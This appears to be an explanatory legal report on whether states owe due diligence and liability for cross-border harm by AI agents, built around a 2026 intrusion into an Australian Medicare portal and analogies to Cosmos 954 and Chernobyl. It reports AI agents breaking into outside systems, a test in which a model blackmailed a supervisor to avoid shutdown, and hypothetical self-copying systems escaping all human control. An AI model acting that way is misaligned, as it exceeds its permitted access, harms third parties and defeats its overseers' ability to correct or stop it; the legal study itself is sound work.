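Dias has since written about AI agents for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. The duty would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as states, and would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, the related policy paper, omits the "arguably" and lists the prevention of cross-border harm among governments' existing obligations.

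The post adds the caveat that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable. The 2021 chapter had treated unpredictability as a reason for more care. The two positions are compatible if a government only has to foresee the kind of harm agents might do. It could know that they might break into computers without knowing which computers or how.

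### What governments accept

In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed using information technology. As UNIDIR explains, a second group added in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or if someone has notified it in good faith. The state should then take feasible steps to investigate and stop the act, but it does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

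CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, part of an online guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, lists twelve governments that regard the duty as binding, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The African Union also affirms the duty but, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, describes diligence as an obligation of conduct that operates "in the context of other primary rules". Israel, New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom have instead called the duty a voluntary norm.

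The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that, because states have described the norm as non-binding, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace. This does not rule out the general duty. If *Corfu Channel* already obliges states to control what happens on their territory, a claimant does not need a separate rule for each new technology. The United Kingdom itself accepts that international law applies in cyberspace on the same basis as elsewhere.

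The US statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2021)* (2021), is more ambiguous. In it, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation. But it added in the next sentence that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". The word "must", in a statement on international law, suggests a legal duty, although American lawyers could describe it as policy. Australia would quote this sentence in any claim.

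A duty that begins when a state is notified is of limited use against AI agents. Nobody could have notified Washington of the Medicare breach while it was happening, because nobody had noticed it. The CCDCOE guide likewise treats due diligence in cyberspace as a duty to act against known or knowable operations. It denies that due diligence includes a duty of prevention, but Coco and Dias think it does. The disagreement matters for AI because an agent can finish its work before any official hears of it.

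The United States might also claim to be a persistent objector, meaning a state exempt from a customary rule because it consistently opposed the rule as it formed. This argument could work against a new rule specific to cyberspace, but it would be much weaker against the general duty, which the ICJ called well recognised as early as 1949.

State practice gives little support to either side. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) notes that states have hardly ever demanded compliance with international law after a cyber incident, and that none has taken such a dispute to an international court. When Australia blamed Russia for the NotPetya malware in 2018, it spoke of deterrence but did not claim reparation. Australia's apparent silence towards the United States after the Medicare breach fits this pattern.

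A general duty of diligence therefore probably bound the United States in 2026, but the duty's application to software was contested. The safest claim would rely on harmful activity that the US government knew about and failed to address.

### What the government could have known

On 18 June the public evidence was mostly about risks. The Just Security post had listed loss of control among the dangers of agents and mentioned Anthropic's report that, in a test, its Claude Opus 4 model had blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations had called for international limits on AI. But in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that current systems were not capable of causing an extreme loss of control, and there was no clear precedent for the Medicare breach.

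Coco and Dias would probably find this evidence sufficient. They argue that because AI is known to fail in situations it was not trained for, a state should know that using it there may cause harm. In their example, a state lets its companies use facial recognition on a foreign ethnic group that the software was not trained to recognise. But that state knows about a specific use and a specific defect. AI agents constantly encounter situations that differ from their training, so a general version of the test would make almost any failure foreseeable, and the duty would come close to strict liability.

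A better argument would rely on Oyarzábal's point about technological capability. Since 2023 the United States has had a federal body that tests advanced models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That expertise might have obliged the government to ask developers how they supervised experimental agents on the open internet. But it does not show that officials should have known about this run, which even OpenAI did not discover until August.

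The guide from NATO's cyber centre gives six conditions for a breach of due diligence, all of which a claimant must meet. The June intrusion falls short on several:

| Condition | Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| A private actor or third state acted contrary to the victim state's rights | Disputed, because states disagree about sovereignty |
| The act came from or through the host state's territory, or infrastructure under its control | Probably met |
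| The act would have been unlawful if the host state had done it | Disputed, for the same reason |
| The consequences for the victim were serious | Not met |
| The host state knew or should have known of the act | Probably not met |
| The host state failed to take feasible measures | Arguable |

By early August, governments that followed the news had learned that the problem was not confined to one developer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Since Hugging Face is based in New York, this was largely a domestic matter, but it showed that agents run by an American developer could attack an outside company. Three breaches by Anthropic's models had also become public. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident involving models from both companies.

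This knowledge came too late to prevent the Medicare breach, but it could have affected the response. OpenAI took almost a month to tell Services Australia what it had documented by 12 August. If the US government had required developers to report such intrusions immediately and had passed the reports on, Australia could have closed the flaw weeks earlier. *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to warn, but in that case Albania must have known of the mines. Nothing published shows that US officials knew of the breach before Australia did, or that anyone else exploited the portal in the meantime.

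By October, cases involving Meta and Google were also known, so the government had evidence about four of the largest American developers. Albanese had disclosed the Medicare breach, and on 23 October Anthropic published its reruns of the GitHub attack. If an American company's agent had entered a foreign hospital's network in November, the United States could hardly have argued that this kind of event was unforeseeable.

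### What reasonable measures would have been

Coco and Dias recommend impact assessments throughout a system's life, including tests of how it behaves in unexpected circumstances. They also want states themselves to avoid developing, buying, selling or using machine learning systems whose decisions people cannot explain, and perhaps to return to older, rule-based programs. Applied to private developers, this stricter advice would rule out today's language models, and courts would be unlikely to treat it as the minimum that diligence requires.

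Just Security proposes testing before and after release, systems to detect failures, and limits on what an agent's design lets it do. A government could turn these proposals into fairly simple rules. Developers would have to keep experimental agents off the open internet unless someone monitored them live, and report any intrusion within days. A federal office would then warn the foreign victim. The UK institute announced similar precautions soon after its own incident, which suggests they are feasible.

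Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI by October 2026. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain unauthorised access. Criminalising hacking meets part of a state's duty, but this law has the same weakness as Australia's offence when nobody at the developer intended the intrusion.

Individual states had gone further. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, though deception of the developer can also be reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have met either condition, and even if it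 had, a report to California would not have informed Australia.

Illinois has its own AI law, SB 315. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the organs of a country's constituent states are organs of that country, so the United States can count the Illinois and California laws as its own measures. But it cannot use its federal system to excuse gaps in them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Citing those laws as proof of diligence would be awkward for the United States while its own Justice Department was challenging them.

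The White House accord on AI of 29 September is voluntary and came more than three months after the Medicare breach. Diligence does not always require legislation, and voluntary promises may prevent more harm than an unenforced law if companies keep them. But *Pulp Mills* requires some vigilance in enforcement, and a government cannot compel a company to keep a voluntary promise. Under the *Alabama* award, a state cannot use its lack of legal powers as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves support a legal duty to report incidents, so it is hard to argue that such a duty would be unreasonable.

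The United States' best defence is that other governments were doing little more. There was no agreed international standard for supervising AI agents, and Australia planned to introduce its own bill only in 2027. A court would have to take this into account. But the diligence required of a state depends on the degree of risk and the state's ability to control it, and Australia does not host a company comparable to OpenAI. The American measures were probably adequate for what the government knew in June, but by October they looked inadequate, especially because no federal rule required developers to report an intrusion.

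### Applying the duty through cloud providers

*From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal for regulating the infrastructure behind AI, would apply states' duties through the companies that supply computing power. A state with a duty of diligence under international law would require these companies to identify their customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activities and, in some cases, suspend access. The requirements would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what the company knew, and how much control it had over the customer or the computing job. The proposal does not claim that the companies themselves have a duty of diligence under international law.

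The proposal mainly addresses deliberate operations that fall short of coercion or force, such as influence campaigns and cyberattacks. It would have been less useful against the Medicare breach. OpenAI's cloud providers knew who their customer was, and checking its identity would not have revealed what an experimental agent was about to do, though records might have helped investigators afterwards.

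Customer checks would be more useful if an agent escaped and tried to rent computing power under a false name. Suspension would also give a government a way to stop an agent after its developer had lost control of it. The reporting requirement covers only defined activities, so it would be consistent with the UN experts' view that states do not have to monitor everything.

Cloud providers could also reduce the problem of divided territory. If a developer in California rented servers in Ireland and Singapore from an American provider, the US government could regulate both the developer and the provider, and the Irish and Singaporean governments could order the provider to switch off the servers on their territory. Each government would have some power over the source of the risk, so it would be harder for any of them to leave the matter to the others. This would fail if the AI system moved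 to privately owned computers or to a country that did not enforce the rules.

### When the harm is catastrophic

Suppose a system copied itself to computers in dozens of countries and no one in the United States could stop it any longer. Every state with a copy on its territory would have to do what it reasonably could once it knew about the copy, but many would lack the expertise to find the copies. Each could also argue that removing its own copies would achieve nothing while copies remained elsewhere.

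The United States would still be responsible for any earlier failure to supervise the developer, though it might argue that the later damage was too remote. *Scenario 07* considers a similar case, in which criminals leak hacking tools developed by one state and another state uses them in an attack. It treats a breach of duty by the first state as doubtful, partly because that state no longer has sole control of the tools and partly because the damage depends on someone else's decision to use them. Loss of sole control would also help the United States in a case involving a self-copying system, but the other reason would not apply because the system could cause damage without an outsider deciding to misuse it.

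Foreseeability would be a bigger difficulty. The incidents of 2026 made further intrusions foreseeable, but they did not show that a system could permanently escape all human control. If the experts had examined that possibility and dismissed it, a government that relied on them might have been diligent. Coco and Dias would answer that even a slight chance of error calls for the utmost care where AI controls something as dangerous as a nuclear power station. Their argument is persuasive for a danger that someone has identified, but a government cannot apply it to a danger that nobody has thought of.

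Reparation would also come too late, because money could not restore human control over a system. A supporter of the duty could reply that it is meant to prevent harm, and that a state breaches it by failing to take precautions, even if no harm has occurred yet.

Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility makes that reply difficult, because under it a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The ICJ applied this rule to genocide in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Coco and Dias accept it for the *Corfu Channel* principle. Their version of the no-harm principle is even less helpful before a disaster, because a state breaches it only if harm occurs and the state then fails to compensate the victim.

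Kreuzer acknowledges that most authorities require harm but objects that this would allow a claim only when it was too late. He proposes that negligence alone should be enough where it is hard to establish when harm has occurred, as he thinks it is with cyber harm. His reasoning would fit a case in which an AI system had copied itself out of a laboratory months before anyone noticed. It fits a sudden catastrophe less well, because the moment of harm would be obvious.

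He also finds support in the Commission's other 2001 text, the articles on preventing cross-border harm. According to its commentary, a state likely to be affected can demand that the host state meet its obligations to prevent harm. That would make little sense if the host state had no obligation until the disaster. But the two texts can be reconciled, because Article 14(3) determines when a breach occurs and does not postpone the duty. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that the duty to act begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Australia could therefore demand better supervision of American developers before any further harm, even if it could not yet claim that the United States had committed a wrongful act.

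The reply works better for specific duties to assess, regulate or notify, as the Costa Rican road case showed for risk assessments. Oyarzábal similarly argues that where a rule specifies what diligence requires, carrying out that conduct is the result the state must achieve. But no court has held that the duty to assess risks under environmental law covers the training of AI models.

A breach before the harm occurred would allow other states to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make the responsible state comply. The breach would not by itself give any court jurisdiction over their claims. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* dispute, so a claimant would need a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction or new American consent. Other governments could still press Washington through protests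 and retorsion (unfriendly but lawful measures), which require neither a breach nor a court with jurisdiction.

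## Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl: liability with and without a treaty

Under the duty to prevent cross-border harm, Australia would have to prove that the United States had supervised OpenAI carelessly. States can spare victims that task by agreeing in advance to pay for damage from a dangerous activity, however careful everyone was. Two Soviet accidents show how much such an agreement matters. In both, the Soviet state ran the machine, nobody intended the harm, and it was clear who had suffered. Canada received C$3 million for the crash of the satellite Cosmos 954, which a treaty covered, while western European countries received nothing for Chernobyl, which was far worse but had no such treaty covering it.

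### A reactor falls from orbit

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had given Canada no warning. Later that day, the Soviet ambassador said the reactor's design should have ensured its complete destruction in the atmosphere. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA, that reproduces the Canadian claim, records that Canada received fuller answers to its questions only in March and May.

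The search lasted until October. All but two of the fragments that Canada recovered were radioactive, some at lethal levels. The operation cost nearly C$14 million, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. Canada left out costs it would have paid anyway, such as government staff wages.

Canada based its claim mainly on the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), called the 1972 Liability Convention because it opened for signature that year. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth. Canada therefore had to show damage, but not that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. The convention limits damage to death, injury, impaired health and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory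 unfit for use, and it presented the cost of the search and clean-up as the cost of restoring the land.

Canada also argued, beyond the convention, that the satellite's intrusion violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability had become a general principle for all high-risk activities. *After the Fall*, an analysis in a Canadian law journal, contends that the convention left no room for a separate claim under general international law.

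No tribunal ruled on these arguments. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, in a protocol that mentions neither the convention nor liability. If the talks had failed, either side could have asked for a claims commission, but under Article XIX its award would have been only a recommendation unless both had agreed to be bound. That may help explain why Canada accepted half of what it had claimed. The settlement is a weak precedent for the convention's meaning, though Canada would have found the negotiation much harder if it had first needed to prove fault.

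### How space law deals with private companies

Cosmos 954 belonged to a state, but companies now operate most satellites. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise private activities. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

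Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes the ordinary tests of attribution largely unnecessary. If a private American satellite operator breached the treaty, the United States would be responsible even if it had not instructed the operator or exercised effective control over it.

Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, observes that the article does not explicitly require fault, or even a wrongful act, and that its relationship to Article VI is unclear. Under the Liability Convention's more precise rules, a launching state is strictly liable for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight, but when one spacecraft damages another in orbit, its launching state is liable only if there was fault. The distinction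 is sensible, because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight and can do little to protect themselves from it.

States thus removed two obstacles, attribution and fault, by agreement. If similar rules had applied to AI in June 2026, Australia would not have had to show what US officials knew about OpenAI's training run or that unauthorised access violates sovereignty, but it would still have had to show damage. Copying statistics does not destroy property, so Australia might have recovered nothing, or at most the cost of investigating the breach and making the portal safe, on reasoning like Canada's.

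### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Sweden discovered the fallout through its own detectors, according to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*. A history of nuclear liability law from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) puts the deaths at 31, not counting later cancers, and the cost over two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Instruments detected the radioactivity as far away as Canada and Japan, and contamination across Europe left farmers with food they could not sell.

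No state is known to have brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had not joined any convention on nuclear liability, so there was no treaty to base a claim on, and it had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The general law was also unsettled. *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, a May 1986 article in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the law professor Phillip Trimble, who said that countries had not been held responsible for cross-border pollution "apart from specific treaties". Another professor, Edith Brown Weiss, thought that the *Corfu Channel* judgment at least obliged the Soviet Union to give timely and adequate notice.

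The affected governments probably also held back because several of them ran reactors and might one day have been defendants themselves. In 1979 Canada had argued that strict liability already applied to every highly dangerous activity. That argument would have covered a reactor, but no government is known to have made it against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union refused to compensate foreign victims of Chernobyl. In 1991 the British prime minister told Parliament that Britain had received no compensation and that the Soviet Union was not a party to the liability conventions. Some farmers had to rely on payments from their own governments. This complicates the gap argument, because Chernobyl involved a state actor and identifiable victims. The Soviet Union had not agreed to an obligation to pay, and the victims had no court in which to enforce one.

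### What the nuclear conventions covered

Two families of conventions on nuclear accidents already existed in 1986. Western European states had adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and a wider group adopted the Vienna Convention in 1963. Unlike space law, they make the operator of the reactor liable rather than the state. Governments wanted a nuclear industry, but builders and suppliers feared ruin after an accident, so the conventions gave each side something:

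- The operator is liable without fault, and a victim has to prove only that the accident caused the damage.
- Nobody else is liable, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling.
- States may cap the operator's liability, and the operator must hold insurance or other security up to the required amount.
- Claims generally expire after ten years.

The caps were low. The Paris Convention limited an operator's liability to about $22 million at 2006 exchange rates, though a supplementary convention added public money up to a total of about $430 million. The Vienna Convention allowed caps as low as $5 million, at the gold value of 1963. Both conventions mainly covered personal injury and property damage, and victims generally had to sue in the country where the accident happened.

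Even if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention, farmers in Britain and West Germany would have gained nothing. Their countries belonged to the Paris system, and neither convention covered damage in the territory of the other's parties. The two systems for reactors differed from the one for satellites in almost everything except fault:

| | Space objects that cause damage on the ground | Reactors under the conventions of 1986 |
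|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The launching state or states | The operator, with some public money in western Europe |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No |
| Is there a cap? | No | Yes under Paris; optional under Vienna |
| Where does the victim claim? | The victim's state claims through diplomatic channels, then before a claims commission | Usually in the courts of the country where the accident happened |
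| How long is there to claim? | Generally one year after the damage, or after the victim's state identifies the launching state | Ten years |

### Notification came before liability

Governments moved fastest on warnings. Flakus and Johnson (1998) note in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* that states adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, one on notification and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to tell the agency and the affected states the time, place and nature of any accident that may spread radioactivity across a border. The assistance convention provides a framework for requesting and giving help.

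A state could accept both conventions at little expense and without admitting that it owed anyone money. Reforming liability took much longer. A 1988 protocol linked the Paris and Vienna systems, but governments did not agree until 1997 to raise the Vienna system's minimum liability to about $430 million. The 1997 text also extended cover to damage wherever it occurs, to environmental harm and to the cost of preventive measures. Some governments wanted states to be liable, because only a state could pay for another Chernobyl, but the negotiators kept liability with the operator and allowed public funds to supplement it.

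States could follow the same order for AI, since a treaty on reporting serious incidents, which Amodei requested at the Security Council, would be easier to negotiate than one on compensation. A reporting treaty would work less well for AI than for reactors. Radiation from Chernobyl reached detectors in Sweden whether or not the Soviet Union reported it, but the victim of an AI agent's intrusion may not notice it, as in the Medicare breach.

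### What an AI version would need

Negotiators would first have to define the activity the treaty covers. Inspectors can count satellites and reactors. For AI, a treaty might use the amount of computing used in training, as the EU's AI Act does when it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities. But such a threshold would cover many harmless models, and a smaller model with the right tools might still disable a hospital. The treaty would also have to say which losses count. If it copied the Liability Convention, it would cover patients who died when a hospital's computers failed, but probably not a bank's lost revenue.

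An equivalent of the launching state is harder to find. Suppose an American company trains a model in the United States and runs it on servers in Ireland, a firm in Singapore uses it, and it damages a power station in Portugal. Under the Liability Convention's approach, this would be much like a joint launch, where every launching state is liable for the whole amount, the victim can choose which to pursue, and the one that pays can ask the others to contribute. This rule would serve Portugal very well, but Ireland might object to paying for a model it had never licensed. Ireland could respond by inspecting its data centres more closely, which would be useful, or by closing them to foreign developers.

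Lawyers usually assume that a launching state remains one for good, even if the satellite is later sold abroad. By analogy, if a developer released a model that anyone could download, the state where it was first released would be liable for whatever strangers later did with modified copies. Few governments would accept that without a limit, such as an end to liability once someone else had substantially changed the model.

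Strict liability also requires the victim to prove causation. This was easy for Canada because one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it and the Soviet government admitted the satellite was its own. The evidence about an AI agent is mostly in the records of its developer and the companies that host it. A treaty could require them to keep those records and establish a presumption that the agent caused the damage if they did not.

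Finally, someone must be able to pay the compensation. The Liability Convention sets no cap on it, which is tolerable because states pay. If an AI treaty made developers liable instead, insurers would want a cap and enough claims data to calculate a premium. They have begun to cover small risks, such as losses from chatbots' false answers, but they have no comparable data for a model that escapes control.

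A liability treaty for AI might be harder to agree on than to draft. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the Liability Convention during the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers does not rule out such a treaty. But each expected to launch satellites and had territory where the other's might fall. *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (Šoljan, 1998) points out that nuclear technology endangers all states, including those that gain nothing from it. Liability for advanced AI would be similarly lopsided, because the few countries that host the leading developers would expect to pay far more often than they collected.

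### Current proposals

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how people in one country could get compensation for harm from AI systems developed or run elsewhere. It covers only harm to third parties, leaving out the losses of developers and their customers. The harms range from a chatbot's false statement about an Australian mayor to military escalation and attacks on infrastructure.

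Tran sorts the risks by complexity and by how quickly someone must respond, and looks for a precedent for each kind. A no-fault fund might suit individual injuries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people injured by vaccines and did not require them to prove that a manufacturer was to blame. For rarer and larger accidents, Tran considers the layers of nuclear insurance. In the current European version, an operator's cover provides at least €700 million, the state adds €500 million, and the participating states together add €300 million. A sudden systemic failure would call for joint intervention like the International Monetary Fund's in a financial crisis. The precedents are weakest for slow and diffuse harm, as climate negotiations show.

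The paper concludes that AI will probably need a combination of strict liability, pooled funds, channelling and risk-sharing between states, but it deliberately proposes no specific institution. It also warns that if governments guarantee a pooled fund, taxpayers bear the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran therefore finds state backing easier to justify where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it directly, which would include the British institute's test runs.

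Channelling is another weak point. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one, whereas the company that deploys an AI model may be a start-up that could never pay. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that channelling lets other negligent parties escape liability. Tran doubts that anyone could choose the right party to hold liable for an AI system when so many contribute to it. That seems too pessimistic for the incidents of 2026, in each of which a single organisation ran the agents, but it is fair for a product that several companies have built on top of someone else's model.

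*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear comparison directly to a takeover by misaligned AI. Its proposal concerns domestic law. Developers would document how they manage risks, and a federal body could certify them, on the model of the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined a cap on nuclear liability with compulsory insurance. AI companies would remain responsible for downstream harm, even when other people misuse their systems. Kierans and colleagues concede that a cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do.

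Domestic reform could give foreign victims a claim in the developer's own courts without a new treaty, but it has also been difficult. The EU revised its rules on defective products to cover software, but in early 2025 it abandoned a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. If governments that already share a legislature and a court could not agree on that directive, a worldwide treaty with strict liability is unlikely soon.

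### Liability when nobody is left to pay

All these schemes assume that a claimant and a defendant survive the accident, so a right to compensation would be worthless if humanity went extinct. Supporters of liability reply that it works before an accident, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Tran lists stronger incentives for prevention among the advantages of strict liability.

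The reply is sound for damage that a company can afford but weakens as the damage grows. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It prevents $10 billion of expected damage, so society should want the company to take it. But if the company has only $1 trillion to lose, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $1 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so on financial grounds the company would not take it. If liability were capped at €1.5 billion, the total of the European nuclear layers, the saving would be only €1.5 million.

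A company can expect to pay nothing in damages for causing extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Insurers would have no reason to charge for the risk, since they would never have to pay a claim. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a strong motive for care, but they have that motive with or without a liability rule.

Liability for smaller accidents could still reduce the risk of extinction. A company that had to pay for every intrusion by its agents would probably monitor them better, and might then also catch a system about to escape for good. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Both ideas depend on small failures happening first and having the same causes as the worst one. If a system behaved well until it could no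 longer be stopped, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is more useful against that danger than the rules on compensation. A state that lets a company launch a satellite without authorisation or supervision breaches it even if the satellite never damages anything. An equivalent article for AI would oblige the host state to license and supervise dangerous training runs. If the host state failed to do so, other states could complain while there was still time to correct the failure.

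## Common concern of humankind and duties owed to all states

If a host state let a company start a dangerous training run without supervision, it might alarm every other government without yet injuring any of them. Two ideas in international law address such problems. *Common concern of humankind* is a status that treaties give to some subjects, such as climate change, to mark them as a legitimate matter for all states. An *obligation erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all") is one that a state owes to the international community as a whole, so even states with no special injury may complain of a breach. Lawyers often mention the two together, but either can exist without the other. A subject can be a common concern even if no state has a duty to act on it, and every state owes all the others a duty not to practise slavery, whether or not a treaty calls slavery a common concern.

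### From Malta's proposal to the climate treaties

Malta put climate change on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 1988, after a warning from the law professor David Attard, according to Climate Home News. Its draft resolution, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), took the phrase "common heritage" from the law of the deep seabed, where it means that no state may claim the minerals and that an international authority manages them for everyone. The resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), used a more modest term, recognising climate change as "a common concern of mankind" because life on earth depends on the climate.

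Climate science was much less certain then. The resolution mentions "emerging evidence" that greenhouse gases "could" warm the planet. The Assembly called for more research, endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had not yet reported, and asked for ideas for a possible treaty. The preamble of the treaty that followed in 1992 calls climate change a common concern of humankind. The biodiversity convention of the same year uses the phrase for the conservation of species and ecosystems, and the Paris Agreement repeated it for climate in 2015. Governments could therefore seek the same status for AI safety before experts agree about the danger.

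### What the status does

These treaties use the phrase only in their preambles, which help courts interpret a treaty but do not impose duties. The phrase mainly makes it hard for a government to dismiss the subject as a domestic affair.

Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, find that the phrase "common concern of humankind" has had some more specific effects. States that cooperate on emission cuts through the Paris Agreement's market rules must report how their arrangements reflect the paragraph of the agreement that contains the phrase. The European Court of Human Rights also drew on the phrase when it allowed a Swiss women's association to sue. But governments do not always want the term. When a conservation body proposed it as a general principle during negotiations on the 2023 high seas biodiversity treaty, the parties preferred "common heritage".

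The International Law Commission argued for years about the term "common concern of humankind" in its work on protecting the atmosphere. In 2015 Shinya Murase, the special rapporteur, proposed a guideline that applied it to atmospheric degradation. Other members objected, and the Commission moved the idea to the preamble and weakened it to "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". China, France and Japan were among the many governments that supported the change. Opinion shifted after the Paris Agreement. Japan and several others asked for the original term, and the Commission restored it in 2021.

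The restored term still has little legal force. The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) explains that the term identifies a problem requiring cooperation from the entire international community, but does not in itself create rights and obligations, and does not entail obligations erga omnes in the context of the guidelines. States' obligation to protect the atmosphere with due diligence comes from a separate provision of the guidelines. By the same logic, a resolution calling AI safety a common concern would not by itself oblige the United States to supervise OpenAI.

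### Cottier's stronger version

The Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier wants the status to have consequences. Cottier and Ahmad (2021), in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, describe a "future principle" with three duties:

- *Cooperation.* States must consult one another in good faith, set up suitable institutions and carry out what they agree.
- *Homework.* Each state must act at home within its means. It may also use measures that have effects abroad, such as conditions on imports.
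- *Response.* States must take proportionate countermeasures against those that evade their share of the work.

Cottier would reserve the status of common concern for cross-border problems that need collective action and are likely to harm global peace, stability and welfare. He and his colleagues have tested the theory on problems including inequality, financial instability, migration and plastic in the sea. A permanent loss of control over AI would meet the threshold if the risk is real, but the Medicare breach would not.

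If states accepted the theory for AI, the United States would have to negotiate about common limits and supervise its own developers. Other states would have to pressure it if it refused. That last duty is the most controversial, because Cottier would require countermeasures from states that have suffered no injury, and it is uncertain whether such states may take them.

The theory would also work better for strong states than for weak ones. Ahmad and Bogdanova concede a similar difficulty over low-carbon technology, where the economies able to impose effective sanctions are also the main sources of the technology. The same is true of the United States and China with AI. Portugal could hardly coerce either of them, but either might use the theory to justify sanctions on a rival's AI industry. Cottier's safeguards include prior notice and judicial review, but judicial review requires a court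 with jurisdiction.

Cottier also accepts that no state has to subscribe to the principle. That makes it compatible with sovereignty, but it lets the host states whose cooperation matters most decline to join. Ahmad and Bogdanova acknowledge that states have moved away from multilateral cooperation since the project ended in 2021. Cottier's three duties are a proposal for new law, so a claimant could not rely on them against the United States today.

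### Has anyone called AI safety a common concern?

No treaty, UN resolution or declaration by governments appears to have used the term "common concern of humankind" for AI safety. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature" and are best addressed through cooperation. This resembles the Commission's explanation of a common concern, but the declaration does not use the term and is not binding.

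The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 includes a commitment to improve international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity", as quoted in The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024). But much of the compact is about giving poorer countries access to digital technology, and a government could support that aim without accepting that loss of control is a serious danger.

The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that on 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what the technology must never do. Türk was speaking as a UN official, so his statement does not show that states have accepted this risk as a common concern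 of humankind.

The General Assembly could grant common-concern status by a vote, which no state can veto. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, so it could now combine the status with a request for advice on a treaty, as it did for climate change in 1988. This would be politically useful even if the United States voted against it, but it would not settle who could complain about a badly supervised laboratory.

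### How states gained the right to complain for everyone

In the 1960s Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's apartheid policies in South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1966 the ICJ dismissed their case by its president's casting vote because they had not shown a legal right or interest of their own. It added that international law did not then allow states to sue in the public interest.

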